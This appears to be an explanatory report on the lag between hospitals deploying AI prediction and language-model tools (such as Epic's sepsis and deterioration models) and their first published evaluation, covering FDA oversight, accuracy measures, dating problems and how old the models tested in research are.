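# Measuring the gap between high-stakes AI deployment and published evaluation

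## How hospitals adopt AI models and how those models are tested

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate how likely a patient is to need intensive care, die during her stay, or return within a month of going home. The models calculate a score from data already in the electronic health record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses. Staff consult the score or receive an alert when it passes a set level. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national US survey in which 71 percent of hospitals reported using predictive AI inside the record in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. The share was 86 percent among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37 percent among independent hospitals. About nine in ten of the hospitals using predictive AI used it to predict risks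 for inpatients.

Missed cases and false alarms can both hurt people. A patient the model misses may get worse with nobody watching. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that false alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who stop paying attention to alerts.

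### From the vendor to the ward

In the 2024 survey, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that sells them their record system. About half used models from other firms, and half had built some of their own. Epic Systems, the best-known vendor of these systems, had 41.3 percent of the inpatient market in 2025.

Epic's Deterioration Index is a typical example of how hospitals adopt an AI model. It estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, measures the models' accuracy and lists the results in documentation for customers. It measured the Deterioration Index's accuracy at three sites. Epic then ships the model with its record software, and a hospital can use it unchanged or first adjust it with data from its own patients.

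After switching the model on, the hospital has to make choices that the vendor cannot make for it. It must set the threshold, which is the score at which an alert fires, and decide who gets the alert and what that person should do, such as call a rapid response team. The same model can therefore work rather differently at two hospitals. In the studies of the Deterioration Index that Patel and colleagues collected, thresholds ranged from 41 to 69.

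Deployment begins when staff start using the model routinely on real cases. Signed contracts, pilots and silent trials (in which the software computes scores that no clinician sees) do not count.

### What regulators check

Often, no government agency has examined such a model before it reaches a ward. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but in December 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains its current interpretation of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January.

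Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria that the FDA (2026) lists:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information about the patient, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, without issuing a specific directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

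The fourth criterion matters most for hospital alerts. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails it because clinicians in a hurry are unlikely to have time to check the reasoning and will tend to defer to the software.

In 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on risk scores. Its 2022 guidance had treated a score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which made the software a device. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA deleted that statement. The agency now says it will not enforce device requirements when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This covers a score for future heart trouble based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not a score for heart trouble in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the line falls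 between those two, and they worried about patients if developers had not properly validated their scores.

The FDA still regards sepsis and deterioration alerts as devices. At a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff discussed an example of each: software that raises an alarm for sepsis, and software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of decline. This position isn't new, since TechTarget reported that the 2022 list included the same two categories. Yet it was only in May 2026 that a company, Bayesian Health, announced the first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. If the company is right about being first, every such monitor that hospitals used before then, in some cases for years,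 lacked clearance. A model can therefore reach patients unreviewed either because the law or the FDA's enforcement policy spares it from review, or because hospitals use it even though the FDA regards it as a device.

A second federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software. Since January 2025, certified products have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, including its training data, validation and performance, and developers have had to apply risk management to those tools. Neither duty requires anyone to commission an outside test, and both end on 28 December 2026 under a deregulatory rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures,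 known as model cards; compliance costs discouraged investment; and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The FDA, however, had itself pulled back from overseeing risk scores nine months earlier. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee these tools. Those committees will now have to write the same disclosures into their contracts.

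### How a good model can raise mostly false alarms

Three measures appear in almost every test of a prediction model. To see how they differ, suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate.

| Score | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| Middle | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Low | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In this example, the hospital sets its threshold so that only a high score triggers an alert. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags, is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 14 of 112, or 12.5 percent.

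The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 20 patients in the table who will deteriorate with each of the 980 who will not gives 19,600 pairs. The patient who will deteriorate has the higher score in 15,092 of them, and the two patients tie in 3,528. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (15,092 + 1,764) / 19,600 = 0.86. This is higher than the best pooled result that Patel and colleagues obtained for an Epic model, which was 0.79.

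The model ranks patients well, but seven in eight of its alerts are wrong because patients who do not deteriorate outnumber those who do by 49 to 1. It wrongly flags only a tenth of these 980 patients, but that still produces 98 false alerts, compared with 14 correct ones. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same model would correctly flag 140 patients and wrongly flag 80. Its positive predictive value would rise to 64 percent, while its sensitivity and AUROC would not change. Moving the alert threshold does not solve the problem. If the hospital with 20 cases also alerts on middle scores, sensitivity rises to 90 percent, but staff receive 312 alerts, of which 18 are correct.

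In one large study at Yale New Haven, the Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.80. At a threshold of 41, its sensitivity was 50 percent and 6 percent of its alerts were correct. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the share of correct alerts to 14 percent but lowered sensitivity to 24 percent. Whether 6 percent is tolerable depends on what staff do in response to an alert. A false alert matters less if it leads to an extra check by a nurse than if it leads to a transfer to intensive care. The AUROC, which vendors and researchers quote most often, is not enough to judge this.

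### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The vendor's fact sheet is normally the first evidence a hospital sees, and it is the weakest. It can describe what the model is for, what data went into it and how well it performed where the vendor tested it. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes how a Stanford team compared the documents for twelve Epic models with 15 sets of expert guidelines. Most of the documents covered the basics, but only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting that supplied their training data, and almost none of the documents weighed the benefit of early warnings against the harm of false alarms. The vendor's numbers are sometimes right, but a hospital can't tell which ones from the fact sheets alone. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.80 for its Deterioration Index, close to the pooled result of 0.79 from outside studies. For its End-of-Life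 Care Index, Epic reported 0.89, while outside researchers found 0.76.

In a local validation, the hospital tests the model on its own patients and records, at the threshold it uses, which may make this the most useful test for that hospital. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* (Fihn, Saria and colleagues, 2022), which has an Epic employee among its co-authors, calls for retesting and recalibration at installation and periodically afterwards. It is less clear how many hospitals do this. Chang and colleagues found that 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 71 percent had checked all or most. These figures are self-reported, and another 15 percent of hospitals said they did not know. For 2023, Chang and colleagues put the share that evaluated their models at 80 percent, while a *Health Affairs* study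 of that year's survey, as reported by MedTech Dive, put it at 61 percent. The lower figure presumably counts only tests on a hospital's own data. Hospitals usually keep their results to themselves, so other hospitals cannot learn from them.

External validation tests a model on patients from institutions that did not supply its development data. A published validation from a single site gives other hospitals evidence to inspect, but they cannot tell from it whether the site was typical. Patel and colleagues found only one study of Epic's model for predicting deaths in intensive care. It came from the Mayo Clinic and reported an AUROC of 0.89, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.90. This result is reassuring about the model's performance at the Mayo Clinic, but less so about its performance at a small hospital with different patients.

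Multi-site validation shows that a model's measured performance can vary widely between hospitals. Across seven Yale New Haven hospitals, the AUROC of the Deterioration Index ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so a researcher with access to only one of them could have judged the model mediocre or very good, depending on the hospital. Such variation seems typical. For every Epic model with more than one study, Patel and colleagues estimated that at least 93 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance.

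These studies all compare scores with what later happened to patients, so they cannot show that the alert helped anyone. A model may correctly flag patients whom the nurses were already worried about, or flag them when nothing more can be done. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the alert to patients or wards by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the model and the staff's response to it. The result still applies only to the version of the model and the way of working that were tested, and a trial may measure only intermediate outcomes, such as how soon patients received antibiotics.

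The strongest evidence is an effect on outcomes patients care about, such as death, complications and return to hospital. Randomised trials that measure these outcomes are the best way to get this evidence, but they are very rare. Even among FDA-cleared AI devices, only three had been tested this way, according to a study summarised in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026).

A hospital that starts using a new model therefore tends to have the vendor's sheet and, if it ran one, its own private check. A published evaluation is a peer-reviewed test by people independent of the maker. Some products eventually get one. Patel and colleagues searched nearly eight years of journals and found 22 studies that tested seven Epic models, two of which had a single study each. The gap is the time from a product's deployment to its first published evaluation, and it is negative when the evaluation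 came first.

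## Which dates to compare and where to find them

The gap is the date of the first published evaluation minus the deployment date. Most products have several plausible dates for each, and the choice of dates can make the measured gap several times longer.

In January 2023, a hypothetical developer releases a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The first hospital starts using it routinely in June 2023, and the 100th does so in March 2024. Researchers post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, in September 2024. A peer-reviewed validation from one hospital follows in June 2025, and a multi-site study in February 2026. The table gives the number of months between each pair of dates.

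| Clock starts at | Preprint | Single-site validation | Multi-site study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 29 | 37 |
| First routine use | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 100th hospital | 6 | 15 | 23 |

A defender of the maker could report a gap of 6 months and a critic a gap of 37, both using correct dates. If the gap ends only with a randomised trial and nobody has run one, then it is at least 42 months as of December 2026, because hospitals have used the tool for that long.

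### Choosing a start and a finish

The release date is usually the easiest to find. But a product can sit unused after release, so counting from that date measures the model's age at publication, not how long patients were exposed to it. The first day of routine use is the natural start, because from then on a mistake by the model can hurt someone. However, the first hospital to use it may be a special case, such as a partner in the product's development, and a year of use at one hospital affects relatively few patients.

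Measuring the gap from the date a product reaches its 100th hospital captures widespread use, but the number is arbitrary, and the date depends on whether one counts hospitals or organisations. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's figure that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025. At that average of nearly eight hospitals per organisation, a product reaches its 100th hospital with about its 13th organisation, perhaps years before its 100th organisation.

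Later end dates generally come with stronger evidence. The most useful default is to measure from first routine use to the first peer-reviewed external validation by people independent of the maker. For the triage tool, that gap is 24 months.

The gap for Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, depends on which publication is used as the end date. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model at five hospitals and was posted as a preprint in February 2019. The first independent validation in a journal came more than two years later. The preprint was not peer reviewed, and it was not fully independent because one of its authors worked for Epic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) compared its results with the preprint's and described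 the preprint as Epic's published analysis.

### When the model changes and the name does not

A product, its version and the general-purpose model beneath it can each change while the name on the screen stays the same. Epic's sepsis model is a clear example. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 as a regression model with fixed coefficients. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, trained its copy on about 250,000 patient visits. Two hospitals running version 2 may therefore have models with different parameters. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale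 of 100.

Old and new versions of a model are also in use at the same time. Harris Health System in Houston switched on version 1 in December 2022, just after version 2 came out. Ostermayer and colleagues published their test of it in November 2024 and noted that it covered version 1 only. By then some hospitals had been running version 2 for more than a year, and the test was of little use for judging their own alerts. Wong and colleagues later ran both versions on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. A hospital on version 2 that relied on the older studies would have underrated its model. The more than 100 organisations still on version 1 in August 2025 could overrate theirs by relying on the newer study's results for version 2.

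Products built on a large language model are harder to date, since a vendor can replace the model without renaming the product. Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, discuss a 2026 study in which researchers used GPT-4, a model from March 2023, to make 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines easier to read. At least one pharmacist found something missing in 30 of the 153 subsections. Nelson and Wright argue that some of these omissions may come from using a single model in a single pass, and that the study covers only one model at one moment. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a newer model would avoid them. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* compared models by release period. Later groups generally scored higher on average, but models within each group differed a great deal. The paper advises hospitals to consider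 freezing the version they use and retesting before they upgrade.

The same language model can also reach users through different products. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* describes a test of five chatbots on questions about a childhood chest deformity. The researchers used the public desktop apps and web page instead of the API because they wanted to see what families would see. Their results apply to those products at the settings tested, and may not apply to a hospital product built on one of the same models.

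A workable rule is to count an old evaluation for a new version only if both versions give practically the same outputs for the same patients. To check this, a hospital or vendor can run both on the same stored records and compare which patients trigger an alert. Unless nearly all the alerts match, the new version needs its own evaluation, and the gap is measured from the day that version enters routine use, even if the maker has good reason to think it is better. For software that writes text, the wording varies from run to run, so reviewers would compare the number and seriousness of the errors instead.

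Under this rule, retraining a model or replacing a language model requires the check, but changing the screen layout does not. A new alert threshold doesn't change the model's scores, so an older study still counts if it reported results at that threshold. When each hospital trains its own copy of a model, only a local validation can test that copy, because a published study tests the vendor's training method.

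Suppose the maker of the triage tool replaces its model in January 2025, and the validation published that June used records from 2024. The validation then covers only the old version. If the multi-site study of February 2026 is the first to test the new version, that version's gap is 13 months, while the product's gap remains 24 months. When a vendor updates its product every few months, its customers may always be using a version that no published study has tested, even if each update improves the software.

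### Where start dates come from

Publication dates are printed on papers, but deployment dates are much harder to find, and regulators' lists don't supply them. Laurent (2026), in *AI Adoption in US Hospitals Statistics*, points out that the FDA's list of AI devices, with 1,615 entries in September 2026, records which devices may be marketed, not whether hospitals use them.

Vendors know which customers have switched a product on, but researchers need their cooperation to get that information. For *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) got Epic's permission to use its customer data on ambient scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded conversation. They counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had installed such a tool or was still installing one in June 2025. They acknowledge that this misclassifies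 some hospitals, for example where a system had rolled the tool out at only some of its sites. Start dates from such a list will tend to be too early, which makes the measured gap too long. A list from a single month also shows only that use or installation had begun by then.

Hospital surveys cover more of the country but usually ask about kinds of AI, not named products. The main US source is the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, which about half of hospitals answer. It can date a technology's spread to within a year or so, but the results come late. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) came out in October 2026 with figures from a survey that had closed a year earlier. Respondents also may not know the answer. In the 2024 survey, those at 5 percent of hospitals did not know whether their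 hospital used generative AI.

Changes in how a survey words its questions or counts its answers can look like changes in use. Richwine and colleagues report that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 rate. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives the 2024 rate as 31.5 percent, but that figure covers only tools integrated with the record system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61 percent, so use of integrated tools nearly doubled. Use of predictive AI integrated with the record appears to fall, from 71 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025. Hospitals probably did not switch off their models on that scale, and the two figures were measured differently. Chang and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of the 2024 figure, whereas Richwine and colleagues kept them in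 for 2025. The 2024 question also covered apps that staff launch from the record, and the 2025 survey had a separate question for tools that were not integrated.

Press releases and news reports give exact dates, but often for a contract, pilot or plan rather than for deployment. They can also be unclear about what a survey measured. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported that 75 percent of 120 US health systems surveyed were using at least one AI application. HIT Consultant (2026), citing a survey by the same firm, gave 75 percent as the share that "have implemented or plan to implement" one. Both descriptions can be true only if every health system in the sample that planned to implement an application was already using one.

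Procurement records, where hospitals publish them, show when a hospital signed a contract or paid. Staff may start using the software months later or never, so using the contract date also tends to overstate the gap. A model bundled with the record system may not appear as a separate purchase.

The most exact dates are often in the evaluation papers themselves. Ostermayer and colleagues, for example, report that Harris Health switched on its sepsis model on 4 December 2022. However, a product may have been in use elsewhere before such a date, and a product that nobody has evaluated has no such paper. A switch-on date also doesn't show how much a product was used. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1 percent of visit notes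 involved it. The gap should be measured from January, when the software was first used in real visits, but any estimate of patients affected should be based on the number of notes, not the number of clinicians with access.

When sources disagree, keeping the earliest and latest plausible dates is better than picking one. If the triage tool's first customer announced a contract in March 2023, but the earliest firm record of use is from September, the gap to the single-site validation is between 21 and 27 months.

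### What hospitals mean by "adoption"

A hospital that reports adopting a tool may have bought a licence, started a pilot, begun installation or put the tool into full use. Most surveys merge at least two of these. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) separated several stages in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. In autumn 2024 they asked 67 non-profit US health systems about 37 uses of AI, and 43 systems completed the survey. For each use, a system could report that it had no activity, was developing or piloting a tool, had deployed one in limited areas, or had fully deployed one. The table adds up their counts in three ways.

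| Use of AI | Any activity | In use in at least limited areas | Fully deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient notes | 100% | 60% | 14% |
| Early detection of sepsis | 88% | 67% | 48% |
| Imaging and radiology | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Summaries of inpatient charts | 79% | 7% | 0% |

Depending on how adoption is defined, the same survey can be cited to show that every system had adopted ambient notes or that one in seven had. The definition also changes the ranking, because ambient notes lead when any activity counts, but sepsis detection was fully deployed at more than three times as many systems. If deployment means routine use on real cases, the middle column is the closest match, since it excludes pilots and includes systems that use a tool routinely in only a few departments.

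People who cite the survey's numbers tend to drop these distinctions. Yang and Graetz write that all responding systems reported using ambient AI, although 17 of the 43 were still developing or piloting it. The sample also isn't typical of the country. The 43 systems are members of the Scottsdale Institute, which says they include 856 hospitals, or 14 percent of the US total. Poon and colleagues caution that these members may have more money and be further along with AI than the average system.

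### Is peer review the wrong finishing line?

Hospitals can test a model on their own patients before they deploy it, and researchers can post a preprint as soon as they have written it. Measuring the gap to the date of journal publication may therefore exaggerate how long doctors worked without evidence. Poon and colleagues write that traditional ways of sharing evaluations, including journals, may not keep up with health AI and tend to favour positive findings.

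Journals add some of the delay, but probably not most of it. Oregon Health & Science University, one of the sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, started using version 2 of the sepsis model at the end of August 2023. The paper came out 30 months later, in February 2026. The team had finished its analyses in August 2025, so the remaining steps, including peer review, took about six months. Preprint studies suggest similar delays. In *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, half of the 329 preprints reached a journal within a year, and the median delay for that half was 5.3 months. The median excludes slower papers, so the typical delay must be longer. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* reports a median of 186 days for the preprints that reached a journal. Using the preprint date instead of the journal date might therefore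 shorten the measured gap by about half a year, while the full gap can be several years.

It would also count many papers that no journal publishes. *Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints* followed 3,343 preprints from 2020 and found that 52.1 percent had been published in journals by October 2022. A hospital committee would have had to judge the rest without peer review, though they were not necessarily wrong.

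Publication is the better end date for measuring when everyone else could know how a model performed, although local validation is the right one for judging whether one hospital took care. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 of the sepsis model silently from March to August 2024, before considering it for clinical use, so it had its own evidence before any of its patients depended on the alerts. Other hospitals could read the results only when Dutta and colleagues published them in April 2026. Many hospitals depend on such papers because they do little testing themselves. In the national survey for 2024, 76 percent of hospitals in larger systems had checked all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals.

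The preference for positive findings is harder to answer. If hospitals don't publish unfavourable tests, a poor product can look untested, and its gap will seem longer than the actual wait for a test. Nobody can count these unpublished tests, though journals do sometimes publish bad results. Ostermayer and colleagues, for example, reported that the Houston alert caught only 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within its six-hour window.

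### Reporting several gaps side by side

Researchers should publish several gaps for each product, because no single pair of dates is enough for every question. For the triage tool, the main figure would be 24 months, from first routine use to the first independent peer-reviewed validation. The other figures would be 15 months to the preprint, 32 months to the multi-site study and at least 42 months without a trial. Researchers should also report the version each study tested, the source of the start date and any local validation a hospital is willing to disclose.

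Comparisons between products need the same pair of dates for each, because gaps of equal length can describe different situations. The triage tool's first use, at one hospital, came 15 months before the preprint, which had not been peer reviewed. The gap between the tool's adoption by a 100th hospital and the single-site validation was also 15 months, but at least 100 hospitals were using the tool throughout that time.

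## How old the tested models are when studies appear

Measuring the gap requires a deployment date, which is hard to find. Model age at publication, the time from a model's release to the publication of a study that tests it, is easier to measure because both dates are usually public. Researchers can therefore track it across thousands of papers without contacting deployers such as hospitals.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By February 2026, when Axios discussed the study, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The findings may well hold for GPT-5.2, but tests of the older models can't show that.

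### The lag in medical research

In an analysis posted in September 2026, one team searched PubMed, the main index of medical journals, for work on large language models published from January 2023 to June 2026. They found 11,628 records, with 52 from the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 from the second quarter of 2026. Only 2.5 percent of the records had a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

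About half of the records named a model in the title or abstract. For each of these, the team calculated a lag in quarters of a year:

lag = *q* − max *r*(*f*, *q*)

Here *q* is the quarter in which the paper appeared, *f* is a model family that the paper names, such as GPT-4 or Llama, and *r*(*f*, *q*) is the quarter of that family's latest release up to *q*. If a paper names several families, the formula uses the newest of these releases.

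The formula can understate the lag because it uses the latest release in a model family, even if a study tested an earlier one. The Oxford study came out in the first quarter of 2026, when the latest releases in the GPT-4 and Llama families were GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, both from the second quarter of 2025. The formula therefore gives a lag of three quarters. The newest models the researchers tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3, dated from the second quarter of 2024, so the true lag was seven quarters.

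Even with this allowance, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Other parts of the method can overstate the lag. The team's published search patterns count any mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, whose last release the team dates to early 2023. A 2026 abstract that mentions only "ChatGPT" therefore gets a lag of at least three years, whichever model the study used. The GPT-4 pattern, as printed, also misses the spelling "ChatGPT-4o".

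The team's table of release dates also stops at the end of 2025, so no paper from the second quarter of 2026 can have a lag below two quarters. Yet some researchers test models almost immediately after release. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* tested five chatbots on 21 and 22 April 2026, including one released on 20 April.

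The figure of 6.08 could therefore be too high or too low, but the increase is probably real. The team also ran the analysis on only the papers whose newest model family had a release since the start of 2024, which excludes papers that mention only "ChatGPT". The lag in these papers still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter, or about three quarters over the whole period.

### How much of the increase is ageing

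The average lag can rise even if researchers haven't become slower. Once a developer stops releasing new versions of a model, each later study of it has a longer lag because the model is older. The average would therefore rise if researchers kept testing the same models. The PubMed team estimated how fast it would have risen in that case and compared this with the actual rise.

Suppose researchers test only two models, A and B. A's maker has abandoned it, while B's maker updates it often enough that its lag never changes.

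| | Lag of A | Lag of B | Share of papers on A | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 quarters | 2 quarters | 50% | 2 quarters |
| A year later, shares unchanged | 6 quarters | 2 quarters | 50% | 4 quarters |
| A year later, actual shares | 6 quarters | 2 quarters | 25% | 3 quarters |

If the shares had stayed fixed, the mean lag would have risen by two quarters. It rose by only one because half of the researchers who had been testing A switched to B. Switching therefore offset 1 − 1/2, or 50 percent, of the ageing. The offset would have been zero if nobody had switched and 100 percent if everyone had, since the mean would then have stayed at two quarters.

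The team did the same with its dozens of model families, holding each family's share of papers at its 2023 level and letting only the lags within families change. The mean lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329, so changes in the families' shares offset 56 percent of the growth (1 − 0.329/0.753), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50 to 65 percent.

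Researchers moved to newer models, but only fast enough to offset a little over half of the ageing. The true share may be higher, because a group that switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o but kept writing "ChatGPT" in its abstracts would count as not having moved. The calculation also doesn't show why others stayed with old models, whether because of cost, habit or a study plan they had already fixed.

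### Why randomised trials test older models

Randomised trials, the studies hospitals most need, tested the oldest models. Among papers published at the same time, trials had a median lag 4.6 quarters longer than other empirical studies. Sixty-two percent of trials, compared with 16 percent of preprints, tested a model family that the team counted as discontinued because it had had no release since the start of 2024.

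The obvious explanation for the models' age is that trials take a long time. Researchers usually choose the software first, then recruit participants, follow them up, analyse the results and go through peer review. The best model available at the start could easily be obsolete by the end of this process.

The PubMed team argues instead that the choice of model causes the lag. Among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged only 0.02 quarters more than other designs (confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55). The team reasons that if slow trials were the cause, trials in this group should also have tested older models.

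That comparison rests on the 22 trials that had not tested a discontinued family. They were 38 percent of the trials with a datable model, so there were about 58 such trials in total. The team acknowledges that 22 trials could reveal only a large difference, and that trial length may still have some effect.

The lag formula understates the lag of slow trials, which is a more serious problem than the small number. It gives the Oxford study, which was randomised, a lag of three quarters instead of seven. Any trial of the original GPT-4 published after GPT-4.1 came out gets the same reduction, however long it took. Finding no difference between trials and quicker studies in this group is therefore weak evidence that trial length doesn't matter.

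Trial length could also explain why so many trials fell into the discontinued group. GPT-3.5 was a current model in early 2023. If researchers chose it then and published in 2025, their trial counts as a test of a discontinued family, and the team would attribute the trial's lag to the researchers' choice of model.

Vague naming may also account for some of the 62 percent, because a trial that mentioned only "ChatGPT" would have counted as a test of GPT-3.5 even if its participants had used something newer. Half of the trials that named a model gave no version, access date or technical setting in the title or abstract. Only 17 percent of studies comparing several models omitted all three.

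Trials probably test older models than other studies, but nobody has yet separated the possible causes. A better test would be to check how old the model was when each trial enrolled its first participant. If it was already old, the researchers chose an old model, and if it was new then but old by publication, the trial was slow.

Few trials exist to examine this way. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials that used data from real patients. The PubMed team's larger number includes papers from later months and, presumably, trials with invented cases.

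### Measuring capability instead of age

A model's age is a crude measure of how outdated it is. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a study of one has the same lag as a study of the other published at the same time. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* also warns against using a model's release date as a guide to its clinical performance.

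Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the tested models were behind the frontier, the most capable model available at the time of the test. They began with 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, a general index of research. Of these, 18,574 met their criteria, mainly that the paper tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a quantitative result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and used a language model to extract the details of each paper.

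The analysis used capability scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, the analysis subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the frontier model on the test date.

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The frontier advanced by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the median gap amounts to roughly ten months. The time between testing and publication adds to this lag.

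The distance grew by 4.07 points a year (confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), as the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. The growth was uneven. The median distance was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2023 median is exactly the distance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which suggests that the typical paper that year tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was already available. In 2024, GPT-4 was the most commonly tested model and was still close to the frontier.

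### The missing test dates

Identifying the frontier at the time of a test requires the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor could get usable full text for 4,757 papers, and only 18.4 percent of those gave a test date. For the rest of the sample, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. An earlier test date means a less advanced frontier, and so a smaller distance. They recalculated the results with other delays:

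| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median distance | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points | 6.03 points |
| 90 days | 12.63 points | 5.12 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points | 4.07 points |
| 270 days | 7.74 points | 3.07 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 1.83 points |

The distance is positive and growing in every row, but its size varies almost fourfold.

For the 746 papers that disclosed a usable test date and tested a model with a score, no assumption about the date is needed. Their median distance from the frontier was 3.52 points, or roughly three months of progress. At least a quarter of these papers tested the frontier model itself.

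The figure of 10.45 may be too high. The figure of 3.52 is close to the result for a delay of a year, so perhaps most tests took place about a year before publication rather than six months. But authors who report their test date may also be more careful and more likely to use a current model. One could test this by ignoring the 746 known dates and applying the 180-day rule to those papers. The rule would be at fault if their median rose to about 10, whereas a median still near 3.5 would mean that these papers differ from the others. Until someone reports that comparison, 3.52 is the safer figure for papers with known dates, and the median for all papers is uncertain.

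The 180-day rule may also distort comparisons between types of paper. The median was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints on arXiv. Preprints tend to appear sooner after a test than journal articles, so assuming the same delay for both probably makes the models tested in preprints look closer to the frontier than they were.

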